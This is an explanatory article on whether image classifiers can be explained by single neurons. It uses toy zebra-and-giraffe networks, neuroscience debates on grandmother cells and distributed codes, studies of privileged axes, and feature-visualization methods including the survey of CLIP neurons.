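# Explaining an image classifier by its individual neurons: stripes, necks, zebras and giraffes

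## What the single-neuron explanation claims

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "giraffe". Since the early 2010s most image classifiers have been neural networks, which compute the answer through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many labelled photographs and adjusts the constants in the arithmetic a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. Because no programmer writes the rules, anyone who wants to know how a trained network tells a zebra from a giraffe has to look inside it and work backwards.

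In the single-neuron explanation, one neuron detects stripes, another detects long necks, and the network weighs the two. This explanation combines several claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. Part of its appeal is that it is easy to follow. Meta AI (2020) gave this as a reason why researchers so often look for neurons that respond to a single class of image: a neuron that is active only for cats looks like the "cat" part of the network.

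### From a photograph to a class score

A digital photograph of a zebra is a grid of pixels, each consisting of three numbers, for red, green and blue. These numbers are the network's input. A neuron, or unit, is a computing element of the network that takes in many numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight (a constant set during training), adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The neuron's output for a given photograph is called its activation.

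*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example. A neuron receives three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and its weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Its activation is 0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6, or about 0.67. A second neuron receives the same inputs, but its weights are −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so the ReLU sets its activation to zero. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to the sum before the ReLU, and a negative bias makes a neuron harder to activate.

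Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. The layers between the input and the final scores are called hidden layers, and nobody specifies what a hidden neuron should respond to. In networks for images, most of the early layers are convolutional, which means the network applies the same small detector at every position of the image. This produces a map of responses, and the detector and its map together are called a channel. If some channel responded to vertical stripes, its map for the zebra photograph would have high values along the animal's flank and values near zero in the sky. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" for a single position in the map, but the papers they discuss mostly count the whole channel as one neuron. This suits a stripe detector, because an animal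 is striped wherever it stands in the picture. The mean or maximum of the map can be used when a single number is needed.

According to *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpreting machine learning, the first convolutional layers usually respond to edges and simple textures, later ones to more complex textures and patterns, and the last ones to objects or parts of objects. Further layers then connect these activations to the classes. The network ends with one neuron per class, whose activation is the class score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

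### A toy network with two hidden neurons

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to state the stripes-and-neck explanation exactly. Let s = 1 if the photograph shows stripes and 0 if it does not, and let n = 1 if it shows a long neck and 0 if it does not. The hidden neurons copy these values, h1 = s and h2 = n. The class scores are

zebra score = 2·h1 − h2

giraffe score = 2·h2 − h1

so that stripes count for "zebra" and against "giraffe", and a long neck does the reverse. An ordinary zebra photograph has s = 1 and n = 0. Its zebra score is 2 and its giraffe score is −1, and softmax gives a zebra probability of e² / (e² + e⁻¹), or about 0.95.

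Ablating h1, which means fixing its activation at zero, makes both scores 0. The two classes then tie at a probability of 0.5, so the network favors neither zebra nor giraffe. Only h1 made the two scores differ for this image, and without it the network gives the zebra the same output it would give a plain brown horse.

| Photograph | h1 | h2 | Zebra score | Giraffe score | Zebra probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
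| Zebra | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.95 |
| Giraffe | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Zebra and giraffe together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Zebra, with h1 switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The toy model leaves out the hard part, which is computing s and n from pixels. Its hidden layer has one neuron for stripes and one for necks only because it was designed that way. A different hidden layer, in which neither neuron stands for stripes or necks, can give exactly the same scores.

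### Four claims in one explanation

Someone who explains a real network this way makes four claims about it. The first, *detection*, is that the neuron responds to stripes and little else. The second, *dependence*, is that changing the neuron changes the decision. The third, *composition*, is that the class follows from the weights on the parts, so a reader who knows the activations and the weights can work out the answer and see why the network gave it. The fourth, *coverage*, is that the named neurons account for most of what the network does. All four are true of the toy network, but small changes to it break them one at a time.

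Suppose training had produced a second stripe neuron, h3 = s, and had split the outgoing weights between the two. The zebra score is now h1 + h3 − h2 and the giraffe score is 2·h2 − 0.5·h1 − 0.5·h3. The zebra photograph still gets 2 and −1. With h1 switched off it gets 1 and −0.5, so the zebra probability is about 0.82 and the classifier still answers zebra. Neuron h1 detects stripes perfectly, but the decision hardly depends on it. In the extreme case, all of h1's outgoing weights are zero, and it detects stripes without affecting any answer. DeepMind (2018) studied this difference between detecting a feature and affecting the answer in real classifiers. Its researchers contrasted an "easy to interpret" neuron, active only for cats, with a "confusing" one that is on or off for a seemingly random set of pictures (a burger, a giraffe, a house). Because how easy a neuron is to interpret does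 not show how much it matters, they then deleted neurons and measured the change in performance.

Dependence can hold when composition fails. Let g = 1 if the photograph shows grassland and 0 otherwise, and add a neuron k = ReLU(h1 + g − 1) between the hidden layer and the scores. Because of the bias of −1, k is active only when stripes and grassland occur together. Let the scores be 2·k − h2 for zebra and 2·h2 − k for giraffe. A zebra on the savanna scores 2 for zebra and −1 for giraffe, as before, and switching h1 off produces the same tie as before. An experimenter who used only savanna photographs would therefore find that both detection and dependence hold. But a zebra in a stable yard scores 0 for both animals, even with h1 fully active. "Stripes count for zebra" thus misdescribes how the parts add up, because stripes count for zebra only when the photograph also shows grassland.

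An explanation can have composition without coverage. If the toy network had eight more classes (bird, cat, dog, horse, cow, sheep, elephant and monkey) and sixty more hidden neurons that nobody had managed to name, the weights on h1 and h2 might still decide between zebra and giraffe exactly as in the table, but we wouldn't know how the network tells a cow from a sheep. Real networks are much larger. *Learned Features* counts over 5,000 channels in the convolutional layers of Inception V1, an image classifier. An attempt to match all 512 channels in one late layer of VGG, another classifier, to human concepts found no match for 193 of them.

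The most awkward case is the one in which everything holds except detection. Suppose h1 responds to black-and-white coats instead of stripes. The network's only two hidden neurons still account for everything it does, switching h1 off still produces the tie, and the weights still add up as they should. But the name is wrong, because a giant panda turns the neuron fully on and a tiger leaves it at zero. An experimenter can't find the mistake with ordinary zebra and giraffe photographs, however many there are, because the two properties always go together in them. Testing whether the neuron detects stripes requires pictures of other things.

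Composition and coverage make the explanation worth having. *Learned Features* describes an imaginary network that tells huskies from wolves and in which every unit stands for one known concept. An analyst could find the "husky" unit and check whether it draws on the "dog snout", "fluffy fur" and "snow" units of the layer before. This would show, without any tests, whether a snowy background can mislead the network. The chapter adds that real convolutional networks are not perfectly like this. Some researchers have nevertheless adopted the idea as a research programme. The essay *Zoom In* proposes to treat individual neurons, and even individual weights, as worth serious investigation, though this would take thousands of hours of tracing connections. *Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons that respond to curved lines, says that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful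 circuits, there would be a path to reverse engineering the whole network. It also acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether networks consist of meaningful features.

### Freiesleben's two conditions

Much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the word "represents". In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) complains that machine learning researchers are vague about what they mean by it and so offer anecdotes instead of testable hypotheses. He proposes that a part of a model represents a concept if the part is active when the model processes instances of the concept (coactivation), and if removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction (functional role). In his example, a network represents addition in some part if that part is active each time the network adds, and if the network without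 it can no longer do sums that it could do before.

Coactivation corresponds to detection and functional role to dependence, though neither fit is exact. As worded, coactivation requires only that the neuron be active when stripes are present. The black-and-white neuron meets this condition for every zebra, and only the "little else" in the detection claim rules it out. Freiesleben's wider account of concepts also supports this restriction, since he holds that having a concept includes being able to decide fairly competently whether it applies to a thing. Functional role is stricter than bare dependence, because removing the neuron must take away what the concept was doing for the network, not just change something. The toy network meets this standard too. With h1 off, it can no longer recognise zebras, while a giraffe photograph gets the same scores as before because h1 was already zero.

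Freiesleben accepts that both conditions come in degrees and that perfect representation is the exception. From his reading of the experiments, he doubts that single neurons in trained networks meet both at once, but he says he would be persuaded by a network whose individual units coactivate with human concepts and whose predictions no longer depend on those concepts once the units are removed. His conditions concern whether one part represents one concept. They don't address composition or coverage, which a full explanation of a classifier also needs.

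### Which datasets contain both animals

A direct test of the explanation needs a network trained to name both zebras and giraffes, but the most widely used set of training photographs has no giraffe class. That set is ImageNet-1k, the standard version of the large ImageNet collection of labelled images, with 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images. The full class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* includes zebra as class 340, between sorrel (a horse) and hog, but does not include giraffe. It does include other striped animals, such as the tiger, and other long-necked ones, such as the ostrich and the llama. A network trained on these classes may well contain neurons for stripes or for necks, but it has no giraffe score for them to feed into.

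Two other well-known datasets include both zebras and giraffes. COCO has 330,000 images and 80 object categories, and zebra and giraffe are next to each other in the list of category names on Hugging Face. Its makers designed it for finding and outlining objects in ordinary surroundings, not for giving each photograph one label. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the paper that introduced it, reports that images contain 3.5 categories on average and that only 10 per cent contain a single category. A COCO photograph can show both a zebra and a giraffe, and then "which of the two?" has no right answer. A smaller set, COCO-Animals, suits a classifier better. It has about 38,000 images in ten animal classes, including all of COCO's zebra and giraffe images, but it was assembled for *A U-Net Based Discriminator for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), a paper on programs that generate images.

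The other dataset is Animals with Attributes. ISTA (2017), the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, distributes the second version, which has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attribute values for each kind. galilai-group's *AWA2* page lists the 50 classes, including giraffe and zebra, and Xian, Lampert, Schiele and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, confirm that the original version has the same 50. The attributes describe each class rather than each photograph, so a close-up of a zebra's muzzle carries the same values as a full view of its flank. The attributes alone therefore cannot establish whether a neuron responded to stripes that were in the picture.

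Applying a network already trained on ImageNet-1k to this dataset raises a further problem, because its training included many photographs labelled "zebra" and none labelled "giraffe". Xian and colleagues found that every method they tested was more accurate on test classes included in ImageNet-1k than on other classes, so a comparison of the two animals would be uneven from the start.

Much of the experimental evidence on single neurons concerns other classes, such as dogs, cars and kinds of scenery, and applies to zebras and giraffes only by analogy.

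## One neuron per feature or a pattern over many

The single-neuron explanation assumes that a network has a neuron dedicated to stripes. A network can also represent stripes as a pattern of activity over many neurons, none of which stands for stripes by itself. Neuroscientists and psychologists were debating which method the brain uses long before large image classifiers existed, and most of their arguments also apply to classifiers.

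A *local code* gives each feature its own neuron, while a *distributed code* represents each feature as a pattern over many neurons, each of which takes part in many features. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) drew the distinction in nearly these terms in their chapter *Distributed Representations*.

### How much each code can hold

Suppose a layer has N neurons, each either on or off. A local code, which uses one neuron per item, can represent N items, while a distributed code can use all 2^N on-off patterns. Ten neurons can therefore represent ten items with a local code and 1,024 with a distributed one, which would be enough for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. An intermediate code that turns on exactly three of the ten neurons for each item has 120 patterns. Neuroscientists call a code sparse when only a small share of the neurons is active for any one item.

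Hinton and colleagues also valued distributed codes because similar items have similar patterns, so what a network learns about one carries over to the others. In their example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do too.

The cost appears when several items are present at once. Let four neurons code for four animals, with zebra as 1100 (the first two neurons on, the last two off), giraffe as 0011, tiger as 1010 and ostrich as 0101. A photograph of a zebra and a giraffe turns on all four neurons, but so does a photograph of a tiger and an ostrich, and the next layer can't tell them apart. In a local code the first photograph gives 1100, the second gives 0011, and there is no confusion. Psychologists call this problem the superposition catastrophe. (The name is older than "superposition" as a term for storing more features than there are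 neurons, and the two are different things.)

The figure of 2^N holds only when one item occurs at a time. If any combination of M items may occur, the layer needs 2^M different patterns, so N on-off neurons can handle at most N items, the same number as a local code. Distributed codes regain their advantage when few items occur together, and Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme worked only under that condition. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, cite earlier work in which networks developed local codes when researchers trained them to keep several items active at once.

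A local code for features still leaves some ambiguity. In the toy network, s = 1 and n = 1 could mean a zebra next to a giraffe or a single striped animal with a long neck. To distinguish the two, the network has to represent whether the stripes and the neck are in different places. *Redundant representations are required to disambiguate simultaneously presented complex stimuli* treats this as an assignment problem, in which two separate representations can be matched only if they share a feature, such as position.

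### The grandmother cell

Barlow (1972) argued for single neurons in *Single Units and Sensation*, calling his view a neuron doctrine. He proposed that perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word can name. He thought a whole scene would take more than one of these neurons, and called them "cardinal cells" to contrast them with a single "pontifical" cell. There would be many cardinal cells, with only a few active at once.

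"Grandmother cell" was a mocking name for a more extreme view, that one neuron fires for your grandmother and nothing else. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the name to a story Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969, about a surgeon who removes all the cells that respond to a patient's mother.

The view looked less absurd after Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005) published *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One neuron fired for various pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people, animals or buildings. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. People now call such neurons "concept cells".

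In *Sparse but not "Grandmother-cell" coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), Quian Quiroga and colleagues nevertheless denied that they had found grandmother cells. If only one neuron in the region coded for Aniston, electrodes that record a few dozen neurons would almost never find it, so finding one suggests that many neurons respond to her. The same reasoning suggests that each neuron responds to many things, because if it responded to only one, the pictures shown in a short session would be unlikely to include it. Gale and colleagues say the Aniston experiment used about 100 pictures, and cite an estimate that between 50 and 150 others would also have activated the neuron. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a code based on visual features with the classical view that neurons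 in these regions encode a person's identity whatever the picture looks like.

In *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells*, Bowers (2009) argued that neuroscientists had dismissed local codes too quickly, and that single-cell recordings fit them better than the distributed codes that psychologists' network models usually learned. He mainly argued that critics had misunderstood how local models behave. In a local model of reading, the word "dot" also somewhat activates the unit for "dog", because the two words look alike, but the unit still codes for "dog". A neuron that responds to several things may therefore still stand for only one of them.

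Plaut and McClelland (2010) replied, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, that Bowers had too narrow an idea of distributed codes. A sparse distributed code also contains highly selective neurons, so finding such neurons doesn't count against it. They also asked what it means for a unit to stand for one thing if it responds to others. This seems to be the central question, and it applies equally to a classifier. If a neuron fires strongly for zebras and weakly for the shadow of a fence, Bowers could call it a stripe neuron with some stray responses, while Plaut and McClelland could use the same recordings to call it one element of a pattern. The disagreement matters only where the two descriptions make different predictions, for example about the effect of removing the neuron.

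Other neuroscientists no longer treat the single neuron as the natural unit. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The Population Doctrine in Cognitive Neuroscience*, describe brain activity as a point moving through a space with one axis per neuron, and look for meaning in directions and regions of that space. Single neurons can still respond in an orderly way under this view. According to *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Chang and Tsao found that about 50 shared axes encode the identity of a face, and that each neuron responds in proportion to the face's position along them. An experimenter can describe quite precisely what such a neuron does, even though no neuron stands for a particular person. Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026), in *GAC update*, argue that many apparent contradictions about the neural code arise because researchers leave their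 terms undefined, or because some describe single neurons and others describe populations.

### The toy network with mixed neurons

The toy network can be rebuilt with a distributed code. In the first version, the hidden neurons were h1 = s (stripes) and h2 = n (long neck). Let the new hidden neurons be

h1' = s + n

h2' = 1 + s − n

and let the class scores be

zebra score = 0.5·h1' + 1.5·h2' − 1.5

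giraffe score = 0.5·h1' − 1.5·h2' + 1.5

Substituting the first pair of lines into the second gives the original network's scores, 2s − n for zebra and 2n − s for giraffe. The table confirms this for each kind of photograph.

| Photograph | h1' | h2' | Zebra score | Giraffe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Giraffe | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Zebra and giraffe together | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
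| Horse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron means "stripes" or "neck". h1' has the same activation for a zebra as for a giraffe. h2' is half active for a plain brown horse, but it is easy to mistake for a stripe neuron because it is fully active for a zebra and inactive for a giraffe. The network still represents stripes, since 0.5·h1' + 0.5·h2' − 0.5 equals s for every row of the table. Stripes are now a direction in activation space, a fixed mixture of the two neurons, instead of a single neuron.

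The training labels don't rule this version out. With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 3(s − n) in both networks. Training therefore rewards the network for getting s − n right, but not for computing s and n separately. One neuron carrying s − n, suitably shifted, would be enough. In fact, the probabilities in this version depend only on h2'. Switching h1' off lowers both scores by the same amount, so every probability stays the same. Switching h2' off gives every photograph, including the zebra, a giraffe probability of about 0.95, because h2' is also zero for a giraffe.

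With more classes, the hidden layer would have to preserve more distinctions, but it still wouldn't have to represent each one with its own neuron, because the next layer can recover s and n from the mixtures.

### Why neurons may still be special axes

If networks had no activation function, the choice between the two versions would be arbitrary. Anyone could mix the neurons of a layer in any reversible way, undo the mixing in the next layer's weights, and get the same output for every image. The activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. This is why h2' includes the constant 1. Without it, the neuron would receive s − n, which is −1 for a giraffe, and the ReLU would replace that with zero. With the compensating constants of 1.5 also removed, a giraffe photograph would then score 0.5 for both animals.

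A network may also benefit from giving a feature its own neuron, because the ReLU can filter out weak evidence for one feature only if that feature has a neuron to itself. Let x be the evidence for stripes and y the evidence for a long neck, and suppose that a fence casts a faint striped shadow on a giraffe, so that x = 0.2 and y = 1. A stripe neuron with a bias of −0.3 outputs zero, because its sum is negative. A neck neuron with the same bias outputs 0.7. A mixed neuron that receives x + y, with the same bias, outputs 0.9 instead of the 0.7 it would output without the shadow.

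This is a reason to expect the neurons to be special axes, but it doesn't prove that each one carries a single nameable feature. A ReLU is just as useful for detecting combinations of features. For example, the earlier neuron k was active only when stripes and grassland occurred together.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) formalizes the argument about the activation function. It considers two separately trained networks that match up to a linear mapping, meaning that weighted mixtures of one network's neurons reproduce the other's. If the networks match this way on both sides of a layer, then under certain conditions they must also match neuron by neuron there. For minimal networks, the neuron-by-neuron match then spreads backwards from the output one layer at a time. A layer is minimal if each neuron computes something distinguishable from what the others compute. This is a strong condition,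 and the earlier toy network fails it because two of its stripe neurons are identical.

### Preferred axes in brains and networks

If neurons are special axes, separately trained networks should tend to arrive at the same ones. Khosla and Williams (2023) explain in *Soft Matching Distance* that the popular measures for comparing networks can't show this, because they give the same result after a rotation. A rotation replaces the neurons with mixtures of them but keeps all the distances between activation patterns. They proposed a measure that matches individual neurons across networks. It ignores the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary, and lets a neuron split its match among several partners when the networks differ in size. Using it, they found that the responses of single neurons recur across networks, and across brains, more than chance would produce, even in deep layers.

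In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025), Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla applied this idea layer by layer to convolutional image classifiers. They trained two copies of the same network from different random starting points, paired each channel in one copy with a channel in the other, and computed the average correlation between partners. Then they rotated one copy at random and paired the channels again. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the layers of each network trained on ImageNet.

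| Network | Original neurons | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

Rotation lowered the match in every layer of these four networks. In networks trained on a smaller dataset, CIFAR-100, it lowered the match in almost every layer, and one ResNet50 layer matched about 3 per cent better after rotation. The rotated networks still match fairly well, so a high correlation between neurons is weak evidence for special axes on its own, and only the difference between the columns supports them. Kapoor and colleagues found no comparable effect in vision transformers, which are newer networks that process an image as a set of patches. Their result therefore supports special axes in convolutional networks but not in image classifiers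 generally.

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found preferred axes in brains as well. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that had learned from the same kind of input. They take this as evidence that preferred axes can arise without faces or food having any built-in importance, since the networks start with no information about either. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage.

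It is less clear whether the activation function is the cause. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues trained 180 small image classifiers while pushing one layer of each either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference classified more accurately, and the gap grew in deeper layers. They credit constraints such as the activation function, but their experiment varied the alignment and not the activation function. Their measure of alignment also reflects the overall arrangement of the activation patterns as well as the individual neurons, so pushing a network away from the reference may have disrupted a good arrangement along with the axes.

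In language models, the main stream of activations has no activation function acting on each neuron, so its neurons should not be special if the activation function is the only cause. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 such models and found that the neurons are slightly special. They predicted each neuron of one model from its best single partner in another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original neurons and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the difference was positive in all 12 comparisons. It was close to zero before training and grew during training, so the models mostly learn it. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately and so also treats the neurons as special axes.

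The best possible rotation did much better than the original neurons in every model, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes only "partially canonical". They add that the original neurons came much closer to the best rotation in Khosla's work on vision networks. The single-neuron view therefore seems to fit image classifiers, or at least convolutional ones, relatively well.

### Searches for single-concept neurons

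Two networks could agree on every neuron without any neuron having a meaning that people can name, so De Varda and colleagues also tested for meaning directly. They took properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how strongly a word evokes sight or sound, and looked for the single neuron that tracked each one best. On average, the original neurons beat randomly rotated axes, which are random mixtures of neurons, by only 0.02 to 0.05 in correlation, depending on the property. The best rotation again did much better than the original neurons, which means that in these models a well-chosen mixture of neurons tracks a nameable property better than a single neuron does.

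Gale and colleagues counted local codes in much simpler networks in 2018. The inputs were strings of 500 ones and zeros, divided into ten classes. Strings in the same class shared a block of ones and were otherwise random. The dataset was small enough to test every neuron on every input, which nobody can do with a brain. They counted a neuron as local if its activations for one class were all clearly above, or all clearly below, its activations for everything else. Usually between 0 and 10 per cent of the hidden neurons were local. ReLU neurons produced slightly more local codes than neurons with a smoother activation function, though possibly only because they trained faster.

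The local codes depended heavily on the set-up. They disappeared when Gale and colleagues corrupted about 40 per cent of the shared block, which suggests that a class needs a reliable common property, such as stripes in zebras, to get a local code. They became more common with heavy dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step. Networks averaged about 18 local neurons without dropout, 16 to 21 at the usual settings of 20 to 50 per cent, and 74 at 90 per cent.

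The most relevant finding for image classifiers is that very few local codes appeared in the hidden layer when the network had one output neuron per class, as image classifiers do. Gale and colleagues concluded that local codes are unlikely in the layer just before the class scores and more likely in the middle of a deep network. Their data were strings of bits, so applying this conclusion to photographs is a large extrapolation. Their test also looked for neurons that identify a class, whereas the stripes-and-neck explanation needs neurons that identify features, and in their data the class and its shared feature always occurred together.

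*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) reports the most explicit recent search. Knauer and Rodner examined TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, on hospital emergency records, with diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each neuron, they computed how unusually strong its association with a code was, and then that code's share of the neuron's associations with all the codes. This share is the neuron's selectivity, which would be 1 if the neuron were associated with only one code. The highest value they found was 0.73, for a neuron linked to congenital malformations. The best candidates reached statistical significance in two of four prediction tasks, but Knauer and Rodner report that they found no grandmother cells. Even 0.73 may overstate the neuron's selectivity, because the score covers only the concepts on the list, and a shorter list tends to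 raise it.

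## Finding what a neuron responds to

The searches for single-concept neurons started from a list of classes or concepts, but researchers studying image classifiers more often start from a neuron. They gather images that strongly activate it, and a person works out what the images have in common. A computer can pick these images from a collection of photographs or generate them from scratch.

### Picking photographs from a collection

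To pick photographs, the researcher runs the network on a large set of pictures left out of its training, records the neuron's activation for each, sorts the pictures by activation and looks at the top ten or so. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write the top picture as

x' = the x in I that makes ⟨φ(x), e⟩ largest

where I is the set of pictures and φ(x) is the list of activations that picture x produces in the layer. The list e has a 1 in the neuron's place and zeros everywhere else. The angle brackets mean "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products", which here leaves only the activation of the chosen neuron. The notation looks roundabout for a single neuron, but it also covers mixtures of neurons, because e can be any list of weights.

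Photographs can't separate stripes from black-and-white coats, or from anything else that zebra pictures have in common, such as upright manes or dry grass.

### Drawing an image by gradient ascent

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that a synthesised image can separate what causes a neuron to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. The computer generates the image to activate the neuron, so a horse should appear with the stripes only if it increases the activation.

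The method, gradient ascent, starts from random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time. Let a(x) be the neuron's activation for image x. The computer looks for an image that makes

a(x) − λ·R(x)

as large as possible, where R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ sets how much the penalty counts. At each step it calculates the gradient, which is a list of how fast this quantity would rise if each pixel value rose slightly, and adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image.

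The three-input neuron from Feucht and Bau's example shows one step. Its weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and its inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. For a neuron this simple, with no penalty, the gradient is the list of weights. Adding a tenth of the gradient moves the inputs to 0.234, 0.398 and 0.701, and the activation rises from 0.67 to 0.78. If the inputs must stay between 0 and 1, repeated steps bring them to 1, 0 and 1. In a deep network, the computer must trace the gradient back through every layer, and the gradient changes as the image changes.

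Without a penalty or other constraint, the synthesised image is mostly fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but makes no sense to a person. Olah and colleagues connect this noise with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier misclassify them. Most work on synthesised images has therefore gone into regularisation, or ways to keep the image natural.

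One approach sets R(x) to the amount of difference between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at every step. This suppresses noise but also real edges, which is a drawback when looking for a stripe neuron. Another approach shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes can build up. A third uses a second model, trained on real photographs, to keep the image realistic. Its results look the most like photographs, but it can be unclear which parts reflect the neuron and which come from the second model.

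Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps per image. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also described the image by its coarse and fine patterns instead of its individual pixels, which slowed the growth of fine noise. They couldn't tell whether this only speeds up the search or also changes which image it finds.

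The image that gradient ascent finds also depends on where it starts. Gradient ascent makes small changes that increase the neuron's response until it reaches a local maximum, which may not be the highest or the only one. If a neuron responds to several kinds of image, a single run shows only one of them. Some researchers therefore start from varied photographs instead of noise. Olah and colleagues synthesise several images together and add a term to the objective that favours differences between them.

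Generating a more varied set of images changed the interpretation of one neuron. A single synthesised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. For another neuron, the varied set showed cats, foxes and cars. The term that makes the images differ can also add unrelated details, such as stray eyes.

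### The survey of CLIP neurons

These methods had their best-known success on CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied the half of CLIP that processes images. For each neuron, they looked at images synthesised to activate it, the photographs that activated it most, and the English words that did so when shown as pictures of text.

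CLIP has a Spider-Man neuron that responds to photographs of the costumed hero, drawings of him and the written word "spider", much like the Halle Berry neuron in the human brain. Other neurons respond to regions of the world, emotions, holidays or styles of art. CLIP has no individual neuron for most of the people it can recognise, and represents them by combinations of neurons.

To estimate how common such neurons are, Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 from the last convolutional layer. They judged 38 (76 per cent) interpretable and nine (18 per cent) polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated things that made sense individually. They could not interpret the other three (6 per cent). Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64 to 88 per cent. OpenAI described the majority of neurons in this network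 as "readily interpretable", but a sample from one layer cannot establish that for the whole network.

The survey also counted neurons as interpretable if they responded to a loose family of things, including a Barack Obama neuron that fired weakly for Michelle Obama. The same people proposed the names and judged whether the neurons had clear meanings, and the percentages don't measure how well anyone could use a name to predict a neuron's response to a new picture.

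Goh and colleagues noticed that a neuron for piggy banks also responded to dollar signs and the word "cheap", and that a neuron for waste containers responded to the word "trash". They predicted that writing such text on a photograph would fool a classifier built on CLIP's activations. To test this, they overlaid text on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7 or 8 per cent of the pixels. The word "trash" changed the answer to "waste container" for 95.4 per cent of the photographs, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" for 46.5 per cent, and dollar signs produced "piggy bank" for 36.4 per cent. The neurons' responses therefore helped predict the classifier's mistakes, though other neurons that respond to the same words may have contributed to the effect.

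CLIP learned from captions, which connect a picture of a thing with its name and what people say about it. A classifier trained only on class labels gets much less of this information. For comparison, Goh and colleagues show a face neuron in Inception V1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

### Random mixtures of neurons

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether a set of top images that clearly belong together is evidence that the neuron has a meaning. They replaced the list e in the formula with a list v of random weights, so the "activation" they maximised was a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer, which nobody would expect to have a meaning of its own. They tried this on a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

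The top images for random mixtures looked as coherent as those for single neurons. One neuron in the digit network seemed to respond to a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and one random mixture to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that information about meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual neurons.

The toy network with one neuron for stripes and one for necks shows why such a result is easy to get. The arbitrary mixture 0.9·h1 − 0.4·h2 equals 0.9 for a zebra, 0.5 for a zebra and giraffe together, 0 for a horse and −0.4 for a giraffe, so all its top photographs show zebras. Other weights can pick out a different kind of photograph, but as long as neither weight is zero, the top photographs are all of one kind and so look coherent. Real networks are less tidy, but they also give similar pictures similar activations, so the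 pictures that score highest along any direction are likely to resemble one another.

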